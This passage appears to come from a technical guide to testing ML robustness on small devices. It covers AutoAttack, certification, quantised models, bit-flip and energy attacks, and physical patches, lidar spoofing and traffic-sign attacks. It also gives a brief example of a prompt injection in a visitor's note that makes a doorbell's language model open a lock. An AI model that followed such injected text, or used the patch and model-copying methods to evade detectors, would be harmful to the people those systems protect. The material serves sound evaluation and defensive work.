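Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this kind of test well known with their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They re-examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues included a checklist of common mistakes in their 2019 guide, but warned against following it mechanically because a useless defence could pass every item.

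### AutoAttack

Most teams have neither the time nor the skill to invent an attack for each model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks and needs no tuning.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and, at set points, check whether the loss is still increasing. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have increased it, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the best point found so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest score and lower ones. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged, so an overconfident model's large scores don't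 make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's answer. The fourth is the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models designed to resist attack. In 48 cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them. One model's robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other version.

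The four attacks together also found more errors than any one of them alone. Another model's accuracy was 79.28% without an attack, and FAB did not reduce it. The Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and all four together reduced it to 18.50%, because other attacks succeeded on some pictures where the Square Attack failed. A tester should therefore combine results input by input, instead of reporting the average for each attack.

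Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test. They did not design it for any particular defence, so an adaptive attack, which is tailored to the defence being tested, may still succeed on inputs where AutoAttack fails.

### How many inputs are enough?

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain result if the tester tries it on too few inputs. For a measured robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

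1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 50% on 100 inputs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. It falls to about 3 points with 1,000 inputs and 1 point with 10,000. If a team tests two detectors on 100 pictures each and gets 50% and 58%, it has little evidence that the second is better.

Recent papers use samples of different sizes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies AutoAttack to 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the usual test images, omits the FAB attack, and reports scores about half a point higher than the public ones. At least for the models in that paper, the difference is small given how much less computation the test needs.

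The margin of error also matters when evaluating testing tools. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated robustness test and reports that one of its checks detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases. That is 92%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 64% to 100%.

The formula accounts only for sampling error, so it leaves out stronger attacks that nobody has tried yet, which can only lower the result.

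### Results in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up to compare defended models, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that designers do not simply learn to pass the standard test. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 models on its four main lists and found none newer than 2024. The best results against L∞ attacks were as follows:

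| Pictures | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

After a decade of work, the best model on the smallest of these problems still misclassifies a quarter of the pictures under attack. Part of that gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures and estimated that about 10% no longer looked like what their labels said. They also forecast that models' accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and estimated that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 data-centre processors.

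The RobustBench leaderboard may not measure a realistic danger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that at a perturbation limit of 8/255, even simple software can detect AutoAttack's images almost every time, and that the attack gets weaker as images get larger. A company could run a detector in front of its model and reject most of these images. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for images that fool both it and the model, and researchers have broken earlier detectors this way.

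Carlini and colleagues give a better reason to keep the test. They accept that most real attacks don't resemble small pixel changes, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A doorbell camera that resists changes of 8/255 per pixel may still miss a person behind an umbrella, which changes thousands of pixels by much more.

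Language models have made robustness harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers had not solved the field's earlier problems and now face problems they cannot clearly define. An image test has a fixed set of allowed changes and a right answer. An attacker can send a language model any text, so there is no limit ε on the size of a change, and testers often have to use another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful. Automatic searches work poorly on text, and people still find the strongest attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating a test.

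Suppose the doorbell's maker adds a language model that reads visitors' notes and can open the lock. A note might contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the model follows as if the owner had given it. A tester can easily tell whether an attack succeeded by checking whether the lock opened. But the tester cannot try every possible note, and can only report how many of the attempted ones worked, which is not a worst-case figure.

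Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that researchers are finally studying real attacks instead of a convenient substitute, and the two views can both be true. A developer of a small detector that processes pictures or sensor readings can still use the well-defined test, and the lack of such a test for language models is no reason to abandon it.

### Proving that no attack exists

Every attack-based figure is an upper bound on robustness. If AutoAttack leaves 60% of the answers correct, the true robust accuracy is 60% or less. Certification gives a lower bound, which is the share of inputs for which it proves that no change within the budget can alter the answer.

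For the linear model above, the proof takes one line. A score of 0.3 is safe whenever 3.5ε is less than 0.3. For a neural network, one method computes a range for every value the network computes. Each pixel lies between x − ε and x + ε, which gives a range for each value in the first layer, then the next, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can succeed. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the method often fails to certify robust inputs.

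When both methods work well, they leave little doubt about a model's robustness. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32% on accuracy under attack, and their own attack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, leaving only 64 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided. Such agreement is rare. Carlini and colleagues note that exact proofs are often infeasible even for modest networks, and that a proof about the test pictures does not cover new inputs.

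Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works on networks of any size. The device makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, no change can alter the result as long as its L2 norm is below

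R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 100 out of 100 copies agree. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of about 0.37. Spread evenly over a picture of 160 by 120 pixels, that is less than one brightness step per pixel. A stronger guarantee requires more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

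The certificate applies only to the vote, so the device has to repeat all the runs for every decision. This takes a lot of time and energy on a small device. The vision device that Moosmann and colleagues built takes about 0.45 seconds for a full cycle at its working power. If the detector accounted for a quarter of that, 100 runs would take 11 seconds, by which time the visitor may have left, and use 25 times the energy of a normal cycle. Smoothing is more practical in the cloud, or for sensors that have tiny models and don't need quick decisions.

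### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence, and the most robust models that Croce and Hein tested all used some form of it. For each batch of training pictures, the developer uses an attack such as PGD to search for the changes that give the current model the highest loss, then trains the model to reduce its loss on the altered pictures, using their correct labels.

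Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues report that with a 10-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual. Their best model also needed 300 million synthetic images. A slightly shallower network of the same design has 316 million parameters, which even at 8 bits each would need almost five times the external memory on Moosmann's device. The extra computation matters little for a small model. The slowest of Hakim and colleagues' intrusion detectors would still train in under 13 minutes with nine times the computation.

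The loss of clean accuracy is often the larger drawback. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary models of identical design. The average loss was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet with L∞ budgets, and 14 on CIFAR-100. It was only 4 points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget of 0.5. The accuracies of the ordinary models come from published papers and software collections that used different training methods, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the loss appears on every list, and papers on robust models seldom mention it.

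Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose an ordinary doorbell detector is 96% accurate on normal visits and fails under every attack, while an adversarially trained one is 88% accurate on normal visits and 50% accurate under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the trained detector is better only when more than 14% of visits are attacks, which no household will experience. If missing an attacker is 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about one visit in 630. That is still a high rate for a front door, but it might be realistic for a warehouse.

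A model that has trained on one attack may also learn to resist that attack alone. The developer should therefore test it with others.

### A minimum protocol for a small team

A team of two or three people can carry out a useful test in a few days if the model is small.

1. Write down what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Define success as well. For the doorbell, an attack succeeds if the highest "person" score falls below the alert threshold of 0.6.
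2. Choose at least 1,000 test inputs before running any attack, and measure the clean accuracy on them. Record missed people and false alarms separately.
3. Add random noise of the same size as the attack budget. If noise alone does serious damage, fix that before going further.
4. Run PGD with 100 steps and several random starts. Double the number of steps, and keep doubling until the result stops changing.
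5. Run the Square Attack with 5,000 queries per input, a label-only attack on a smaller sample, and a transfer attack from a similar model without the defence. If any of these does better than PGD on many inputs, suspect gradient masking.
6. Repeat the test at several budgets, up to one at which accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and plot the curve.
7. If the model has a defence, ask someone who did not build it to spend a few days trying to break it, with full access to the code.
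8. Count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it. Report the result with its norm, budget, attacks, sample size and margin of error, and keep the code and the exact version of the model.

Step 5 is the slowest. Running the Square Attack on 1,000 inputs takes up to 5 million queries. A computer that can run the model 1,000 times a second finishes them in less than an hour and a half.

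AutoAttack is free and open source, as are the libraries Foolbox and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which provide PGD, HopSkipJump and many other attacks. Zarras built another tool, EVAISION, and used it to run four gradient-based attacks on five networks, including MobileNetV2, a design for phones. A team can check its own set-up by loading a defended model from the RobustBench library, which takes a few lines of code. One of the library's CIFAR-10 models has a known robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255. If the team's attacks leave that model with 75% accuracy, the attacks are faulty, and any good result for the team's own model is equally doubtful.

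AutoAttack and RobustBench were made for classifiers that give each picture one label. A person detector returns boxes with scores, so the doorbell's maker would have to write a short function that returns the highest "person" score among the boxes, and direct the attacks at that score.

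## Does a model stay robust when it is compressed and put on a device?

Developers usually attack a model on an ordinary computer, where each of its numbers uses 32 bits. A smart doorbell might run a quantised version, with those numbers rounded to 8-bit integers. Rounding hardly changes clean accuracy, but it makes many attacks fail, so testing the compressed model can greatly overstate its robust accuracy.

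### Rounding turns a slope into a staircase

A common method, which *SANAI* (2026) sets out for a network's weights, divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to the nearest integer:

q = round(w/s), where s = (largest weight, ignoring sign)/127

If the largest weight is 1.27, s is 0.01. Weights of 0.304 and 0.296 both become the integer 30, which stands for 0.30.

The device rounds the values that pass between layers in the same way. Suppose it rounds one of them to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker raises that value from 0.51 to 0.54, it still rounds to 0.5 and nothing later in the network changes. At 0.55 it jumps to 0.6. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a staircase whose gradient is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, so PGD has no direction to follow.

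Rounding hampers the Square Attack too, because a small change often leaves the correct class's lead exactly as it was.

### Why 8-bit models looked safer

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested three small image models against ten attacks, each in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. One model sorts CIFAR-10 pictures, another decides whether a picture contains a person, and the third identifies diseases of coffee plants. Where an attack could run on the 8-bit version directly, they did that. They also altered pictures to fool the 32-bit version and then gave them to the 8-bit one. For CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

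| Attack | 32-bit model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, pictures made on the 32-bit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | – |
| Square Attack (L∞) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

A tester who ran only the Square Attack on the 8-bit model would report a robust accuracy of 82.3%. AutoAttack's images, which contained smaller changes, cut accuracy to 9.8%. The 8-bit model was nearly as weak as the original, but gradient masking had kept the direct attack from finding the weakness. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, 88% of the estimates were zero for the 8-bit model, compared with 70% for the 32-bit model.

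They also conclude that inputs lie further from the decision boundary in an 8-bit model, partly because the Boundary Attack needed L2 changes of 1.38 on average to fool it, against 0.19 for the 32-bit version. Most of this gap probably comes from the Boundary Attack searching poorly, since AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit model in their tests with changes averaging only 0.17. The 8-bit model does keep some advantage against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model. Its pictures end up only just across the boundary, so a slight shift from rounding puts most of them back on the correct side. An attacker can get round this by making the changes a little larger.

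The person detector was no safer. Its 8-bit version got 91.0% of ordinary pictures right and 2.2% of those from AutoAttack.

Every defence that protected a 32-bit model against an attack also protected the 8-bit version against it. However, adversarial training with PGD reduced the 8-bit person detector's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 78.5%. Filters that clean up a picture before the model receives it did very well against small changes, but Costa and Pinto tested them only on attack pictures made without the filter in place. An adaptive attacker would include the filter when searching for changes that fool the model.

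### Copying a model through its answers

An outside attacker doesn't have the 32-bit version, so Huckelberry's team built a surrogate. They sent 50,000 pictures to an 8-bit model, recorded only the label it returned for each, and trained a larger network on those labels. The better surrogates agreed with their targets on 82% to 84% of inputs. The team then used the surrogate's gradients to alter 1,000 test pictures with FGSM or PGD at ε = 8/255, and gave the altered pictures to the target. They repeated the procedure against 32-bit versions.

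| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8-bit | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Person detector, 8-bit | Person detector, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% | 75.7% | 74.4% |

Based on timing 1,000 queries on each of three common microcontroller boards, the 50,000 queries would take between 0.5 and 3.4 hours. The camera's rate of 30 frames a second limited the fastest board. An attacker with suitable pictures could therefore copy a model in an afternoon. The team used pictures from the collection the target was trained on. They argue that someone attacking a doorbell could use public pictures of people, but a model trained on a maker's private footage might be harder to copy.

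On the person detector, the attack lowered accuracy by only 10 to 13 points. The paper suggests that a two-class problem has a simpler boundary, which is harder to push inputs across. Costa and Pinto's result of 2.2% accuracy under attack on the same task counts against that explanation. It seems more likely that the surrogate was a poor copy of the target. The two models agreed 82% of the time, but with two classes random guesses would agree with the target about half the time, so 82% is weaker evidence of a good copy than it would be with ten classes. The surrogate also classified only about 72% of the pictures correctly.

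### Is the weakness specific to quantised models?

Huckelberry and colleagues' results do not support their claims that a compressed model is more vulnerable and that their attack exploits the hardware. PGD lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model by 47.3 points and that of the 32-bit model by 44.6, a difference within sampling error for 1,000 images. On the person detector, PGD did slightly more damage to the 32-bit version.

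The claim rests on a comparison with other attacks, which did far better on 32-bit models than on 8-bit ones. The figures for those attacks come from Costa and Pinto. Their CIFAR-10 model started at 87.5% accuracy, and their L∞ Square Attack used changes of about 0.01, a third of the budget that Huckelberry's team allowed. The comparison also leaves out Costa and Pinto's transfer attacks, which reduced an 8-bit model's accuracy to below 10%. The tendency of direct attacks to fail is specific to quantised models.

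Copying the model is not always the strongest attack. Two attacks that use only labels cut the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 model to 6.5% and 13.0%, though with changes more than twice as large as 8/255. These attacks take thousands of queries for every picture, whereas a surrogate takes 50,000 once and can then be used to produce any number of altered pictures. The label-only attacks did not work on the person detector.

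Whichever explanation is right, a developer has to measure robustness on the version that ships. Direct attacks on that version are not enough, because rounding can hide its weaknesses. The developer can also use the 32-bit original, which they already have, to find adversarial pictures and then count how many of them fool the 8-bit model.

### Running the test on the real board

A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real device while a computer supplies its inputs and records its outputs. In Huckelberry and colleagues' set-up, a second microcontroller replaces the camera. It receives pictures from a computer, sends them to the target board through the camera's connector, and reads the model's predicted label from the board's output pins. The target runs its normal software, so the test covers the finished product's rounding, image scaling and timing, but not its lens or image sensor.

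The attack search should run on a computer, with only the resulting adversarial images sent to the device, because the boards are too slow for the search. The Square Attack in the protocol for small teams needs up to 5 million queries, which would take 46 hours on the fastest of the three boards, at 30 queries a second, and about two weeks on the slowest. Replaying 1,000 of these images takes half a minute on the fastest board and about four minutes on the slowest.

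### Can attackers get hold of the device?

Huckelberry's attacker needs the device in hand for a few hours. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), reported with WIRED in September 2026, describes a group that took down a roadside camera and copied nearly all of its data. The camera was made by Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates.

Flock had described its cameras as protected by encryption. Constantin's *Why just destroy them* (2026) reports that hackers who stole one found several unencrypted sections of storage, one of which held the key to another section containing video and photographs. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) notes that the group did not break into the company's cloud network. It adds that the camera's software detected people, while the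 plate reading appeared to happen on Flock's servers. A thief who takes a camera can copy only the models that run on it.

Physical access is thus a realistic assumption for anything mounted outdoors. In 2025, Flock responded to an earlier researcher's findings by saying that exploiting them required physical access, which now looks like a weak reply. But the hackers wanted to expose surveillance, and neither Cox nor the other reports describe anyone using the copied software to fool a camera.

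An attacker who copies the model file doesn't need a surrogate. They can convert the file's 8-bit numbers back to 32-bit ones and attack the resulting model, which should be at least as close to the target as the original that Costa and Pinto used. A doorbell maker can check for this by giving a finished unit to a tester and asking them to extract the model. If the model is encrypted, the tester can then check whether the key is stored on the same chip.

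### Errors in the stored numbers

A bit in memory sometimes flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and an attacker can sometimes cause this. In an 8-bit weight, the effect depends on which bit flips. The integer 30 becomes 31 if the lowest bit flips, but −98 if the sign bit does. With the scale of 0.01 used earlier, the weight changes from 0.30 to 0.31 in the first case and to −0.98 in the second.

Models with 8-bit weights tolerate random bit errors well, because even flipping the sign bit changes a weight by only half its range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped up to 64 random bits in ten models, and the typical accuracy of most hardly changed.

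However, quantised networks keep a few numbers at higher precision, including the biases, which are constants that each layer adds to its sums and usually take 32 bits. Flipping bit 20 of a bias changes it by about a million steps. In one image classifier, a single random flip among the higher-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 points, while a flip among the 8-bit weights typically did not change it. The weights make up 90% to 99.8% of the stored bits in the image and speech models, so random flips nearly always land on them.

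Abumandour and colleagues then attacked the biases on a real computer using Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. They didn't need to know the model's parameters. The accuracy of a person detector with 211,000 parameters fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, no better than guessing, after an average of about five flips. Storing the weights of other models at 4 or 6 bits gave no protection.

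The computer was a server with ordinary DDR4 memory, and the attacker could already run a program on it. A simple microcontroller runs one program and has a different kind of memory, so this attack would not carry over directly. Flock's camera, which runs about 20 apps on Android, is more like the server, but an attacker would first have to get a program onto it.

The test is easy to run on any device, because a developer can flip bits in the model file and measure accuracy again. The developer should flip weights and biases separately, since an average over all bits would not show which ones are dangerous. A model has so few biases that a doorbell could keep a spare copy of them and compare the two copies each time it starts. The device that Moosmann and colleagues built cuts power to its main processor between events and sets up the network again each time. Errors in its working memory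 should therefore not last beyond one event, but errors in its permanent storage would.

### Inputs that drain the battery

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an energy-latency attack can leave the model's answer correct, so a monitor that only checks accuracy may miss it. The best-known inputs for such attacks are sponge examples. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the first ones raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models.

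A doorbell's detector offers less scope, because a plain image network does the same multiplications for every picture. The work varies mainly in three places:

- Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so a picture that produces fewer zeros costs more.
- Some networks stop early when a picture is easy, and an attacker can make every picture hard.
- Detectors compare overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. With 100 candidate boxes there are up to 4,950 pairs to compare, and with 1,000 there are 499,500.

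Gu and colleagues recommend limiting how many boxes enter the last of these steps. Capping the output doesn't help, because the device has already done the work by then.

To find out what an attack would do to the battery, the maker can use the method in *Is Low Power Enough?* (2026), which adds the energy used on standby to the energy used for each picture:

energy per day = standby power × 86,400 seconds + events per day × energy per event

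Moosmann and colleagues' device uses 19.2 joules a day on standby and 0.0287 joules per event, of which the detector accounts for 0.0088. Its battery holds 6,660 joules. If a sponge attack could raise the detector's share 30-fold, which is a pessimistic assumption for an image network, the battery would last as follows:

| Events per day | Normal pictures | Sponge pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 323 days | 200 days |
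| 10,000 | 22 days | 2.3 days |

Waking the device every nine seconds does far more harm than making it use more energy on each of 50 visits a day. The maker could limit wake-ups per hour, but a burglar could then use up the limit before walking to the door.

The calculation leaves out the energy used to send video. Suppose sending a clip over Wi-Fi takes 5 joules, as much energy as 174 of these events. An attacker who tricks the detector into reporting people who aren't there would then drain the battery much faster than one who slows the detector down. False alarms should therefore count in the energy test as well as in the accuracy test.

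The choice of chip matters too. *Is Low Power Enough?* compares a chip that uses little power on standby with one that uses 5.2 times less energy per picture. The first lasts longer at one picture a day, but the second does once pictures become frequent. A maker who considers only normal use could choose the chip that copes worse with an attack.

These figures have to come from the device itself. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tampered with the training of models for wearable sensors and reported higher energy use. They measured it in software on a desktop PC, where some readings were close to zero, so the results are weak evidence about a battery-powered device. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes a better method, in which the firmware raises an output pin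 while the model runs, a meter records the current during that time, and the tester subtracts what the idle chip would have used. Hardware makes a large difference. The detector in *Hardware-Aware YOLO Compression for Low-Power Edge AI on STM32U5 for Weeds Detection* (2025) takes 1.5 seconds and 51.8 millijoules per picture on a plain microcontroller, while the detector on Moosmann's device, which has special circuits for neural networks, takes 0.08 seconds and 8.8 millijoules.

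### Detecting an attack from the power supply

Power measurements may also reveal altered pictures while a device is in use. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) start from the idea that an adversarial example activates a network in an unusual pattern, which slightly changes the current the chip draws. They put a small resistor in the supply line of each of two microcontrollers and recorded the voltage across it while the model processed harmless inputs. A statistical test compares each new input's voltage trace with those recordings and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

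Across 318,400 inputs and three models, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. It works without access to the model's parameters or examples of attacks, so a company that buys a detector as a sealed file could add this protection itself, which it could not do with adversarial training.

The altered inputs came from three standard attacks, FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and the paper assumes an attacker who works only through software. An adaptive attacker would look for pictures that fool the model and also produce a normal power trace. Harmless inputs could also set off false alarms. The published rates imply that about 68,000 of the inputs were harmless, which is plenty for a laboratory test, but a doorbell also has to work in frost, on a weakening battery and when visitors wear costumes. Before relying on such an alarm, its maker would need to record traces in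 those conditions and count the false alarms again.

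## How are sensors and voice assistants tested against hostile input?

Testers have to carry out attacks on sensors physically, because the signal that reaches the model is rarely the one the attacker designed. Replaying altered pictures through a doorbell's camera connector bypasses the lens, the image sensor and everything in front of them. A burglar can't reach that connector and can only change the scene, for example by wearing a printed pattern. An attacker who aims sound at a microphone or light at a distance sensor can likewise change only what the sensor picks up.

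### Why an attack that works on a file can fail at the door

Suppose the doorbell's lens covers 90 degrees and its detector works on pictures 160 pixels wide. A 24-centimetre printed square on a visitor's chest is about 19 pixels wide at one metre, but only 6 at three metres. When several printed colours fall on one pixel, the camera mixes them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mixing smooths out the fine detail that many attacks depend on. Printers also can't reproduce every colour, shirts crease, visitors turn, and the light changes.

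The *destruction rate*, as used in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), is the share of adversarial images that stop fooling a model after a transformation. If 100 images fool a detector as files, but 80 of them no longer fool it after being printed and photographed, the rate is 80%. A high rate doesn't prove the detector is safe, because the attacker may not have designed the images to survive printing.

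An attacker can prepare with expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. Instead of optimising a pattern for one picture, EOT optimises its average effect over many simulated conditions. To hide a person, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

E[s(t(x, p))]

where x is a picture of a person, t is a randomly chosen set of conditions, s is the detector's "person" score and E is the average over all t. In each round, the attacker's program:

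1. draws random values for rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise;
2. pastes the patch into pictures under those conditions;
3. computes the gradient of the average score and adjusts the patch to lower it.

A detail that works at only one distance does little to lower the average, so the program tends to produce patterns that work at many. The attacker may change the colours inside the patch freely, so no small limit on perturbation size applies. Expectation over transformation (EOT) prepares the patch only for the conditions it simulates. If a tester optimises a patch for one to three metres and it fails at six, the failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust at six metres.

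### Printed patterns against cameras

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, designed a patch that lowers the "person" score, shifts the boxes and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, it cut the average precision of the detector YOLOv9 to 6.95%. (Average precision combines how many people a detector finds with how accurate its boxes are. The team set it at 100% for pictures without the patch.)

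Volunteers then wore a printed patch, 24 centimetres square, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from a camera and at three angles, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The team reports high success rates, especially from straight ahead. But even 20 successes in 20 trials would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 86%. The distances are also too short to test a doorbell, which should send its alert before a visitor comes within 1.5 metres.

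*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested adversarial patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels, and at angles from −90° to 90°. The patches defeated an undefended detector, and two programs that find and remove patches from pictures restored its performance. A third program, PAD, had done well on digital pictures but tended to mistake people for patches, which caused new errors. The test used 540 frames for 30 patches, or about 18 frames each, which is enough to compare the defences overall but too few to show which patch works in which light.

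A patch test also needs a control. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car with a camera drove towards a person holding a sheet of paper. The detector identified the person with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, but failed to detect them when the patch was on the sheet. The blank sheet was needed to rule out that any object in front of the chest would have the same effect.

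To make such tests repeatable, Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a screen and used life-sized cardboard cut-outs in place of people. This let them set the patch's size, position and angle exactly and keep every pose the same. The method works well for comparing two versions of a detector, but it can't replace a test with people, because a lit screen avoids the problems of ink and fabric, and the cut-outs don't move.

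*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes patches on a phone display that stopped a real face-recognition camera from identifying people. A burglar could use the same method. The paper also notes that researchers rarely test commercial cameras whose software is closed.

### Traffic signs that fooled research models but few cars

One of the few large tests of commercial products concerns cars that read traffic signs. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* showed that altered signs could deceive one commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked whether such attacks work on cars in general.

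Researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors, because none of the original code was public. They prepared each attack on two research detectors, then tried it on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research detector. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, in similar afternoon light. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

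| Attack | Success against unfamiliar research models, in the original paper | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and worked on all three drives. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the highest score on research models failed on every car, so the results on those models didn't predict which attack would do best.

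Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store signs they have already recognised. To check, they showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. They kept it until they had passed its position, however long that took.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store it. Divide the approach into m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. Then

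hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

and making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

If an attack has an 80% success rate in each of five stretches, it hides a sign 33% of the time, because it must succeed in all five. A false sign appears almost always, since one success is enough. Applying this calculation to measurements on research models lowered the FTE attack's success rate from 47.5% to 5.2%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Between 15 and 20 metres, FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames, so a car that remembers signs would have stored it.

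The memory can't be the whole explanation. The only car the attacks fooled had it, but the one car without it resisted all six. Differences in the cars' models or image processing probably matter at least as much. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If a sticker that works at 20 metres usually works at 15 metres too, hiding is easier than the formula predicts.

The driving test also has limits. At 5 miles per hour, the cars took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 miles per hour, so they had more chances to recognise each sign than they would have on a road. An attack that failed in all three drives could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, so none of the 28 failures proves on its own that a car is immune, though together they are convincing. The team estimates that its results cover a third of American cars with sign recognition,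 but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

The same arithmetic applies to a doorbell. Suppose a patch hides a visitor in 80% of pictures. If the firmware takes one picture per visit, the patch works 80% of the time. If it takes ten and sends an alert when any of them shows a person, the patch works only 11% of the time, provided the pictures are independent. But taking more pictures also causes more false alarms. A poster that the detector mistakes for a person in 10% of pictures causes a false alert 65% of the time when the firmware takes ten. The model is the same whether the firmware takes one picture or ten, so the maker can't learn how often an attack on the doorbell will work by testing the model alone.

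### False signals for lidar, motion sensors and microphones

Some cars and robot vacuum cleaners measure distance with lidar, which times a laser pulse on its way to an object and back. Each nanosecond of travel time corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance, so an attacker whose own pulse arrives 20 nanoseconds before the real echo can create a false point three metres closer than the object. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks added a few hundred false points, while the best can now alter 99% of the points within an 83-degree field of view. Another attack can erase almost all points across 80 degrees.

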